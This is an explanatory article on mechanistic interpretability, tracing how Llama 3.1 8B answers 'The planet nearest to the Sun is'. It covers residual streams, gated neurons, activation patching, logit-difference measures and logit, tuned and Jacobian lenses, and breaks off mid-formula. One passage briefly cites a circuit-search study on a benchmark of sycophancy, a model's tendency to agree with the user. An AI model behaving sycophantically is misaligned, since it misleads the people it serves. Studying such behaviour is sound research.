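# How a language model produces a factual answer, and why tracing it to single nodes is difficult

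## What happens inside a language model when it answers a question

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and scores every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots run the program repeatedly, adding one piece to the text each time. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large body of writing well, and they stay fixed afterwards. Nobody types facts into the weights, but a competent model that receives "The planet nearest to the Sun is" gives a high score to "Mercury". If "farthest" replaces "nearest", it gives a high score to "Neptune". Neither name is in the prompt, so the weights must somehow supply the answer.

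Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out how. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers have one advantage over brain scientists, since a computer can save every intermediate number exactly. This makes it natural to ask for a log of which nodes fired, and in what order, to produce "Mercury". A node is whatever unit one picks for the trace, for instance a single artificial neuron at a single place in the text. The request is less precise than it sounds, because "fired" and "order" both have unusual meanings in a language model, as following the arithmetic shows.

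Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient example because anyone can download it and examine its internals. Meta released it in 2024, and with about eight billion weights it is small by the standards of 2026. It is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions: 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, 32 attention heads in each layer, and 14,336 neurons in each layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

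### From words to vectors

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries. On a sample of English text its tokens average 3.94 characters, and at that rate the 32 characters of "The planet nearest to the Sun is" would make about eight tokens. A special marker opens the text and takes a place of its own, which brings the total to nine positions. (If each of the seven words is a single token, as is quite likely for words this common, the total is eight. Nothing below turns on the difference.)

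A lookup table then turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, called its embedding. The embedding for "Sun" is the same whether the text is about astronomy or a newspaper. It also doesn't depend on word order, which only has an effect later, inside the attention heads.

From here on the model keeps one running vector at every position, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back in. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector encodes little more than the current token's identity at the first layer, and by the last layer the prediction of the next token can be read directly from it. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares certain directions in the space of possible vectors to sliders, each standing for some property, which the layers move. The comparison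 is idealised, but it shows how one vector can hold many properties at once, each to some degree.

### What one layer does

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update that a layer performs in a single line. For layer $i$ and position $j$ it reads

$$\mathbf{r}_j^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}_j^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}_j^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}_j^{(i)}, \qquad \mathbf{r}_j^{(0)} = \mathbf{e}_j .$$

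Here $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the embedding of the token at position $j$, and $\mathbf{r}_j^{(i)}$ is the residual stream at that position after layer $i$. The term $\mathbf{a}_j^{(i)}$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and $\mathbf{m}_j^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP. Each is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the plus signs mean that the lists are added number by number. The MLP takes its input from the stream after the attention heads have added their output. The formula omits that the model rescales the vector to a standard size before the attention heads and again before the MLP.

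Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones. The weights are positive and sum to one. It then takes a weighted average of what those positions contain and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream:

$$h(\mathbf{x})_j = W_O \sum_{k \le j} A_{jk}\, W_V\, \mathbf{x}_k .$$

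The numbers $A_{jk}$ determine where the information comes from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine which part of it the head copies and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable and that the heads in a layer work independently, each adding its own output. A single head carries only a small part of the vector. For example, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) lists 128 dimensions per head and 4,096 for the stream in the eight-billion-weight model it trains, which follows the Llama 3 design.

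The planet prompts show why the model needs attention heads. Both prompts end in "is", and the model takes its answer from the vector at that last position. Without attention, that vector would depend only on the token "is", and the model would give identical scores for the "nearest" and "farthest" prompts. Heads carry information from earlier words, such as "planet", "nearest" and "Sun", to the last position. Because a head draws only on the same or earlier positions, everything the model computes at the opening marker, at "The" and at "planet" is the same for both prompts, which are identical up to that point.

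The MLP works on one position at a time and does not look at the others. It consists of neurons, and each neuron is a small calculation with three lists of weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set it out for the type that Llama uses, known as SwiGLU. With $\mathbf{x}$ for the rescaled stream vector, the neuron's activation is

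$$\text{activation} = \text{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

Each dot product measures how far the stream points in a particular direction. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor controls how much of the second gets through. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a third list of weights, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, and adds the product to the stream. The MLP's output $\mathbf{m}$ is the sum of these products over all 14,336 neurons.

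In Beckmann's idealised example, a model processes "Michael Jordan plays" in stages. An attention head combines the first name with the surname, MLPs add the association with basketball, and another head copies that information to the end of the text.

### From the last vector to "Mercury"

After layer 32, the model rescales the vector at "is" once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has a row for every entry in the vocabulary. This produces about 128,000 scores, called logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that sum to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If "Mercury" scored 18 and "Venus" 14 (numbers invented for illustration), "Mercury" would be $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable.

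Once the network has produced the scores, a separate rule picks the token, either by taking the highest score or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random drawing, the same forward pass (one run of the network from text to scores) could yield "Mercury" one time and something else another time. A trace can therefore at best explain the score of "Mercury", and it can explain the word that appears on the screen only through that score.

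Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector at "is" equals the sum of 459,777 pieces: the embedding, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads, and the outputs of 458,752 neurons. One can measure how much each piece directly raises the score of "Mercury", but these measurements don't fully explain the answer. The pieces are not independent, because each layer's output depends on the outputs of earlier layers. The sum also lists only neurons at the last position, so a neuron that did something vital at "Sun" appears only indirectly, in the outputs of the heads that copied its result.

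### What "fired" means

The word "fire" comes from biology, where a nerve cell either sends a spike or does not. Some artificial networks come close to this because their neurons use ReLU, or a variant of it, which turns every negative input into zero. *BitSparse* (2026) measured one such language model, Nemotron-H-8B, and found that on average 92.73% of the activations in its feed-forward layers (another name for MLPs) were exactly zero. In that model, the neurons that fired can be clearly identified as the roughly 7% with nonzero activations.

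Llama has gated neurons, and Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that models with such neurons do not produce strictly zero activations. Their activations fall on a continuum, so no clear line separates active neurons from inactive ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with the same kind of gated MLP, a neuron's activations cluster sharply around zero, with long tails on both sides. In the neuron it plots in detail, strong negative values are about as common as strong positive ones.

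When a neuron's activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it, and the subtraction can matter as much as the addition. Arora and colleagues describe neuron 12,056 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, whose negative values occur on plural subjects in English, while its positive values occur, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The sign is also partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. A rule that counted only positive activations as firing could therefore give a different result after a sign reversal that has no effect on the model.

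To classify a neuron as active or inactive, researchers have to choose a threshold. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a neuron in a LLaMA model as activated when its gate value, the Swish factor alone, exceeds zero. This works for comparing overall activation rates, as the study needed to do, but it can mislead when applied to a single answer.

| $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ | $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ | Activation | Gate value above zero? |
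|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | yes |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | yes |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | no |
| −6 | 2 | −0.03 | no |

The neuron in the third row counts as active although it contributes almost nothing, about a hundredth as much as the neuron in the fourth row, which counts as inactive.

Another way to decide which neurons count as active is to test how many can be set to zero before the model loses accuracy. Szatkowski and colleagues keep a layer's largest activations, by absolute size, until they make up a chosen share of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. They report the largest fraction that can be removed while the model keeps 99% of its original accuracy, averaged over nine benchmarks. For the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, this fraction is about 52% in the base model and about 62% in the version Meta trained further to follow instructions. In the base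 model, that leaves roughly 6,900 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer at each position. The fraction varies with the task and tends to grow with model size, from 50% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 74% in the largest. Most neurons are therefore not simply on or off, and although at least half can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy on average, too many remain to give a short list of neurons that fired for "Mercury".

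Another reason size is a poor guide is that the largest activations can be the same for different answers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) studies "massive activations", in which the MLPs amplify the vector at the first token to hundreds or even thousands of times the level of other tokens. These entries would be at the top of a log sorted by magnitude, and they may well be important for keeping the model working. But the first position has the same content in the "nearest" and "farthest" prompts, so it can't explain why the model chooses Mercury in one case and Neptune in the other.

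### What "order" means

Layers run one at a time in a fixed order, and within each layer the attention heads run before the MLP, which gives 64 steps in all. The order within a step doesn't matter. The hardware computes all the neurons of an MLP together as one large matrix multiplication, and if some finish a microsecond sooner, that is only because of how the hardware schedules the work.

The model processes all positions in the prompt in parallel rather than word by word, so it computes layer 10 at "planet" and layer 10 at "is" in the same step. It generates the answer one token at a time. After the model produces a token, such as "Mercury", the program appends it to the text and computes the new position, repeating this until the answer ends.

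A log would therefore give the order of computation, which limits the possible causes, because a neuron can influence another only if it sits in an earlier layer, at the same token position or an earlier one. But the log would not show which of the neurons that meet this condition had an influence. A neuron in layer 5 comes before a neuron in layer 20 whether or not the later neuron uses its output. Effects can also skip layers. What a layer adds to the stream stays there until another layer removes it, so layer 20 may be responding to something that layer 3 added. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can work out an implied direct connection between any two layers, however many lie between them.

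Neurons can also remove some of what earlier layers added. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to strengthen the directions they respond to. In the later layers the tendency reverses, and more neurons weaken those directions. An early push towards "Mercury" might therefore be large but partly removed by the end, and a list of timestamps would not show this.

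### How many nodes there are

The dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B determine the size of a complete log. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two nodes. This makes sense because the neuron's activations at "Sun" and "is" are different numbers with different effects.

| What is counted | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons at one position | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Neurons over nine positions | 9 × 458,752 | 4,128,768 |
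| Attention heads over nine positions | 9 × 32 × 32 | 9,216 |
| Pairs of an earlier and a later neuron at one position | 496 × 14,336² | about 1.0 × 10¹¹ |

(The 496 in the last row is the number of ways to choose two layers out of 32.) The activations are easy to store, since four million numbers at two bytes each take up about eight megabytes. Tracing causes is harder because it requires identifying which earlier neurons affected which later ones. There are a hundred billion candidate pairs at a single position, and about 4.6 trillion if we include influences that travel through attention from one position to another. Most of these links are probably negligible for any given prompt, but nobody can tell which ones from the activations alone.

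### Three questions in one

The question "Which nodes fired?" combines three questions that need different evidence: which nodes were active, which nodes affected the answer, and what the active nodes represent.

Activity is the easy one. One forward pass and eight megabytes settle it, apart from the choice of a threshold.

A recording of a single run can't show whether a node made a difference, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Someone has to intervene, or estimate what an intervention would do, and the result depends on the details. Counts of the neurons that matter can therefore differ widely for the same model. Szatkowski and colleagues found that they had to keep nearly half of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to preserve its accuracy across nine benchmarks. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the same model's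 preference for the correct verb form in sentences such as "The parents are". These results do not conflict, because the first test covered a broad range of abilities and set the unwanted neurons to zero, whereas the second covered a single grammatical contrast and held the unwanted neurons at their average values. A claim about which neurons mattered is meaningful only if it specifies the task and the comparison used.

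A node's meaning doesn't always predict its effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues traced the instruction-trained version of the model on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with a high estimated contribution. They selected 23 whose descriptions made sense and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then turned each group's activations up or down. This changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state", even though that label fits the question.

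In tracing this and several other tasks, the same researchers also repeatedly found 12 neurons that appeared on every dataset and at many positions. These neurons were always active, and their estimated contributions were high enough to include them in the trace, but they seemed to carry no information about the particular question, so the researchers removed them by hand. A neuron may also represent several unrelated concepts rather than one, a possibility known as superposition.

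## Choosing the prompt, the comparison and the measure

Before tracing, researchers have to choose which model to examine, which prompts to give it and how to score the result. A poor choice can produce a convincing trace of a process other than the one they meant to study.

### The model

Tracing requires access to the activations, and most experiments also change them while the model runs. A company that offers its model only through a website or a paid interface returns text, sometimes with a few probabilities, but not the activations. Outsiders therefore work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and only the developers can trace closed ones. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the Dallas question from the previous section in one of the company's closed Claude models in 2025. Arora and colleagues then repeated the case study on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model,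 with similar results.

Open models often come in a base version and an instruction-trained version. The base version continues a text, so "The planet nearest to the Sun is" works as a prompt. The instruction-trained version is designed to take a question and tends to answer in a full sentence, which makes tracing harder.

### CounterFact and the planet prompt

Many studies of factual recall take their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Each of its 21,919 records splits a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. For the relation "plays a sport professionally", filling a template such as "… plays the sport of" with "LeBron James" gives a prompt that the model should complete with "basketball". Each record also has two paraphrases, a false attribute and prompts about other subjects that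 share the true attribute. Meng and colleagues included the false attributes to test whether they could edit a model's memory, for instance so that it places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Tracing needs only the true facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) used 2,000 of the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 2,000 for Qwen3 8B, both open-weight models.

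The planet prompt does not fit this format well because "nearest planet" and "Sun" identify Mercury only in combination. "Sun" alone suggests Mercury no more than Neptune, and "nearest planet" means little until one knows what the planet is near. By contrast, LeBron James's name alone strongly suggests basketball, and one can swap in hundreds of other athletes.

The fact can still be written as the subject "Sun" and the relation "nearest planet", but it is hard to find another subject to compare with the Sun. "Earth" has no clear answer, because Venus comes closest to it but Mercury is nearest on average. It is easier to keep "Sun" and change "nearest". However, Meng and colleagues located facts by disrupting the subject, and they note that they did not investigate spatial or numerical knowledge, so findings from CounterFact may not carry over.

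### Checking that the model knows the fact

A model can answer correctly without recalling the relevant fact. When the correct answer is Mercury, a random guess among the eight planets is right one time in eight, and a model that had only learned to put Mercury first when listing planets would be right every time.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 CounterFact facts that earlier studies had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts, such as inferring a person's country from the sound of their name. By another count, 365 facts were probably too obscure for the model to have memorised. When the answers were traced, MLPs in the middle layers were important for facts the model had probably memorised, but the critical MLPs for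 guesses and shortcuts were in late layers at the last position. Someone who traced a guess, mistaking it for recall, would therefore look for the stored fact in the wrong layers.

To separate confident answers from guesses, Saynova and colleagues required an answer to be among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question. They took the paraphrases from ParaRel, a set of 328 paraphrases for 38 relations that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built for *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Models of that time often changed their answers when the wording changed. For Mercury, the paraphrases could include "The planet closest to the Sun is" and "The innermost planet of the solar system is". Paraphrases would not expose the list-order shortcut, which would produce the same answer for every wording, so one also needs questions with other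 answers, such as which planet is farthest from the Sun.

Rewording a prompt can change which nodes a trace finds, even when the answer stays the same. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared circuits, small sets of nodes and connections that account for a behaviour, in GPT-2 small. For one grammatical task, circuits from two sentence templates had almost no overlap. However, Bayat Makou and Niu (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. In their experiments, a core shared by circuits from most groups of inputs recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest models. A trace of one wording is therefore weak evidence about which nodes the model uses for another, and a difference between the two traces is weak evidence that the model uses a different mechanism.

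The answer should also be a single token. If the tokenizer split "Mercury" into "Mer" and "cury", the model would choose the planet at "Mer", and a trace of "cury" would mostly show how the model finishes spelling the word. Llama's tokenizer usually includes the preceding space in a token, so "Mercury" with a space and "Mercury" without one are different tokens with different scores. A stray space at the end of the prompt is enough to make a tracer measure the wrong token.

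### The contrast prompt

The vector at "is" reflects, among other things, that the text is in English, states a fact, concerns astronomy and should continue with a name. If switching off a node ruins the answer, the node could have been involved in any of these. Comparing the prompt with a second one narrows this down, because the comparison picks out only nodes that respond to the difference between the two.

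Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". A comparison with the same sentence in Italian finds where the model represents the language, and a comparison with "The Louvre is in" finds what handles the landmark. If the two prompts end in "in the city of" and "in the country of", the difference lies in which attribute the model recalls. For the planet, the options include these:

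| Contrast prompt | Expected answer | What the comparison can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planet farthest from the Sun is | Neptune | what selects Mercury over Neptune | what makes the answer a planet |
| The star nearest to the Sun is | Proxima Centauri | what makes the answer a planet rather than a star | processing of "nearest" that both prompts share |
| The main language of Brazil today is | Portuguese | what makes the answer a planet, and which one | what any factual sentence of this kind needs |

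Comparing against the Brazilian sentence identifies the most nodes, but it doesn't separate those that make the answer a planet from those that make it Mercury. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a finished circuit. Even a method that uses only one prompt makes a comparison. For example, when Arora and colleagues have no matching prompt, they score each neuron relative to an activation of zero.

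The result also depends on which word the researcher changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". GPT-2 small has three known attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed only the second "John", they missed most of these heads, but when they changed the two names in the opening clause, they found all three with almost every technique they tried.

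How far this undermines a trace depends on the task. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept its main prompts fixed and varied only the contrasts. On a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with the user, the search failed completely when the contrasts were ordinary text from Wikipedia or the web, because that text lacked the multiple-choice format. The choice of contrast mattered less in *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of a protein model, where different contrasts recovered a shared core of components and mainly changed how many others were included. A contrast in the same format as the main prompt is safer.

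The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the smallest change that removes the relevant cue while preserving the length. The planet pair is slightly worse because it changes two words, from "nearest to" to "farthest from". If the tokenizer keeps "nearest" whole but splits "farthest" in two, every later token shifts by one position, and "Sun" in one prompt lines up with "the" in the other.

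"The Sun's nearest planet is" and "The Sun's farthest planet is" differ in only one word. "Sun" comes before that word, so the model's computation at "Sun" cannot depend on whether the prompt is about the nearest planet or the farthest. In the original wording, "Sun" comes after it, so the trace may look different.

Some studies, including one by Meng and colleagues, add random noise to the embedding of a key word instead of replacing the word. Zhang and Nanda prefer to replace the word, because noise can put the model into states that ordinary text never produces. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the apparent peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as replacement did.

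### The measure

The obvious measure is the probability of "Mercury". Many researchers instead use the logit difference, which is the raw score of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mercury}) - \text{logit}(\text{Neptune}).$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that the right name's score leads the wrong name's by about 3.5 on average. As with the earlier scores for "Mercury" and "Venus", the difference gives the odds, so a lead of that size makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

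Suppose three nodes each change the scores by 2, but in different ways. The numbers below are invented, and the table treats the rest of the vocabulary as a single competing token.

| Effect of the node | Mercury | Neptune | Everything else | Probability of Mercury | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 11 | 14 | 11% | 1 |
| raises Mercury | 14 | 11 | 14 | 49% | 3 |
| raises both planets | 14 | 13 | 14 | 42% | 1 |
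| lowers Neptune | 12 | 9 | 14 | 12% | 3 |

The node that raises both planets' logits equally favors neither planet, so the logit difference correctly stays at 1. If we measure probability instead, that node looks almost as important as the one that raises only Mercury's logit.

Probability also depends heavily on the starting point. If everything else had scored 18 instead of 14, the same boost to Mercury would have raised its probability from 0.2% to only 1.8%, but the logit difference would still have risen from 1 to 3. The logit difference therefore suits a network whose layers add to a running vector, and *Summing Up the Facts* reports that models build factual answers by adding several independent contributions.

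Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can also miss attention heads that make the right answer less likely. In one of their experiments, the right name had an average probability of only 3% in the contrast run, so a head could lower it by at most three percentage points. Measuring probability missed one of two heads known to have this effect, while measuring the logit difference, which has no lower bound, identified both.

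The last row of the table shows a weakness of the logit difference, which rises to 3 although Mercury's score has not changed. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that in the contrast run, where the model strongly favours the wrong answer, anything that merely damages the model can lower that answer's score and look like progress towards the right one. They advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

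To compare prompts, researchers often rescale the result. In activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another, Zhang and Nanda use

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{contrast}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{contrast}}}.$$

If the logit difference were 6 for "nearest" and −5 for "farthest" (again, invented numbers), the gap would be 11 points. If replacing one activation in the "farthest" run with its value from the "nearest" run raised the difference from −5 to −2.8, that activation would have restored 2.2 of the 11 points, or 20%.

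The choice of wrong answer matters too. Subtracting Neptune's score shows what separates the nearest planet from the farthest. Subtracting Venus's score instead shows what separates the nearest planet from the second nearest, which may involve different nodes.

### When the model writes a sentence or reasons first

A chatbot may well reply "The nearest planet to the Sun is Mercury." The score of "Mercury" then depends on both the question and the seven words the model wrote before it.

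The tracer has to decide which token to explain. The opening "The" is a poor choice, since an answer about Neptune would probably begin the same way. The natural target is "Mercury", with the text before it held fixed. For some of their prompts, Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue a CounterFact prompt until it named the right answer, then cut the text off just before the answer and used what remained.

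In a chat, "nearest" appears in both the question and the reply. If we change it to "farthest" only in the question, the reply still contains "nearest", and the model may write "Mercury" anyway. Changing both words avoids the contradiction but does not show which copy the model used.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, make it harder to choose which word to trace. If the steps already include "so it must be Mercury", the final "Mercury" may be mostly copied from there, and tracing it will then lead back to the earlier word rather than to the stored fact. In that case, it is better to trace the point where the model first settles on Mercury. This may not be where the word first appears, because the model might start by listing all the planets. One way to find this point is to replace one "Mercury" with "Venus" and let the model continue. If the final answer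 becomes "Venus", the replaced word influenced the answer and is a good candidate for tracing. If the answer stays the same, the model could be relying on another part of the text or recalling the fact again.

Asking for a one-word answer avoids most of this. But the trace then shows only how the model produces the one-word answer, and the model may reach its usual answer differently.

### Signs of a bad setup

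Several warning signs are visible before any tracing begins:

- "Mercury" still comes top without "nearest". Deleting the word leaves an odd sentence, so "The planet orbiting the Sun is" makes a useful second test. If the answer survives both, the model favours Mercury for some other reason, and the contrast with "farthest" shows only what "nearest" adds to that preference.
- The contrast prompt gives an unexpected answer. Astronomers counted Pluto as a planet until 2006, and plenty of older text calls it the farthest one. If the model prefers "Pluto", then Neptune is the wrong score to subtract.
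- The model's top choice is a word like "a" or "the". It is then still building the sentence, and a trace of "Mercury" would explain a word that the model was not about to write.
- The two runs have nearly the same logit difference. The bottom of the fraction above is then close to zero, and tiny changes look enormous. Meng and colleagues had a related problem when they used too little noise: the overall effect became so small that they could hardly make out the contribution of individual activations.

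## Reading the answer from intermediate activations

Once researchers have a prompt and a contrast, the simplest thing to try is examining the model's intermediate activations. Llama 3.1 8B produces 32 successive versions of the vector at "is", and only the last one has to give "Mercury" the highest score. If an earlier version already contains the answer in a recognisable form, researchers may be able to find the layer where it first appears. Several methods translate an intermediate vector into words or labels without altering the run. They take little compute and often suggest what a model is doing, but a vector can also contain information that the model never uses.

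### The logit lens

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed applying the unembedding matrix, here written $W_U$, to vectors from earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. For the vector at position $j$ after layer $i$ it gives

$$\text{LogitLens}(\mathbf{r}_j^{(i)}) = W_U\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{r}_j^{(i)}),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. These are the scores the model would produce if all the later layers added nothing. The method needs no training, and one saved run is enough to compute the scores at every layer and position.

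Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) shows the output for Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top words are generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. None of these three words is in the prompt, so the list looks like an answer forming in steps.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents "Mercury" along the same direction as the last layer does. As a toy example, suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding matrix reads "Mercury" from the direction (0, 1) and "Venus" from (1, 0). If a middle layer stores Mercury as (1, 0) and a later layer adds (−1, 1), the final vector is (0, 1) and the model correctly answers "Mercury". The logit lens gives "Venus" for the middle layer, although no layer represented Venus.

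In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They add that even where the lens seems to work, its output is hard to interpret because the model may represent the same feature differently from one layer to the next.

### The tuned lens

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a correction for each layer before the unembedding:

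$$\text{TunedLens}(\mathbf{r}_j^{(i)}) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_i\,\mathbf{r}_j^{(i)} + \mathbf{b}_i).$$

The matrix $A_i$ can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the vector $\mathbf{b}_i$ can undo a shift. Representations may undergo these changes between layers, according to the *Tuned Lens* software documentation. In the toy case, $A_i$ would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the lens would correctly read "Mercury".

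Someone has to find $A_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_i$ by training. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one,

$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the complete model gives to token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the probability from the lens. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every token.

This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the model's final answer, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the vector already contains that answer. The lens can reduce the divergence by using anything in the vector that correlates with the answer. If the vector at "is" contained only the ideas "planet", "nearest" and "Sun", a lens trained on enough text might combine them and output "Mercury", even if the model itself didn't make that association until several layers later.

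### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed another correction in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Instead of training a forecaster, they measure what happens when a vector changes slightly. Adding a tiny amount to the stream at one position shifts the final vector there and at later positions. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. For Llama 3.1 8B it would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million entries per layer. The Jacobian lens uses an average of many such tables:

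$$J_i = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\,j,\,k\ge j}\left[\frac{\partial\,\mathbf{r}_k^{(\text{final})}}{\partial\,\mathbf{r}_j^{(i)}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(\mathbf{r}_j^{(i)}) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_i\,\mathbf{r}_j^{(i)}).$$

Here $j$ is the position of the small change, and $k$ is the same position or a later one. The average is over both positions and 1,000 pieces of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. If $J_i$ is the identity matrix, the formula is the same as the logit lens.

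The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" raises the score of "8". In other prompts, the same change might raise the score of "web" or "venom", but in many texts it also makes "spider" itself more likely to appear later. As an invented example, suppose it raised the score of "8" by 2 in one prompt out of 1,000 and the score of "spider" by 1 in all of them. The average would be 0.002 for "8" and 1 for "spider", so the lens would print "spider". The lens therefore lists words that the vector tends to make the model output, now or later, regardless of the current question.

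Anthropic published several outside responses alongside the paper, collected as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attributes the Jacobian method's advantage over the tuned lens to its use of a tiny change to the vector. A change that small doesn't trigger the further processing that a strongly active concept would, so the Jacobian mostly picks up what the vector already contains. The tuned lens is fitted by regression, so it also picks up whatever usually follows from that content.

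Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed Anthropic model, using a prompt with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but it printed only fragments such as "vah" until more than halfway through the model. The tuned lens printed "red" from 38% of the way through and largely skipped "Mars". In the first third of the model, its advantage in predicting the output came almost entirely from $\mathbf{b}_i$, which is the same for every input, so it hardly used the vector there.

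Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens found more of the concepts than either of the other two lenses, but its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. Nanda points out that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current token only slightly outperform the logit lens on these tests, which means that much of the gain comes from counting effects on later tokens. In the last few layers, all three lenses give nearly the same output.

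### The spider experiment

The best-known example from Gurnee and colleagues uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model should answer "8", and the obvious intermediate step is "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. Hugging Face found a similar result on Gemma 3 4B with a shorter prompt. There, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything similar.

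A word in a list could still be a side effect. To find out whether the model used it, the Anthropic researchers had to go beyond reading and edit the vector. Each token has a direction in the stream, given by its row of $W_U J_i$. They put the directions for "spider" and "ant" into a matrix $V$ with two columns, worked out how much of each the vector contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

$$\mathbf{c} = V^{+}\mathbf{r}, \qquad \mathbf{r}_{\text{swapped}} = \mathbf{r} + V\,(\sigma(\mathbf{c}) - \mathbf{c}).$$

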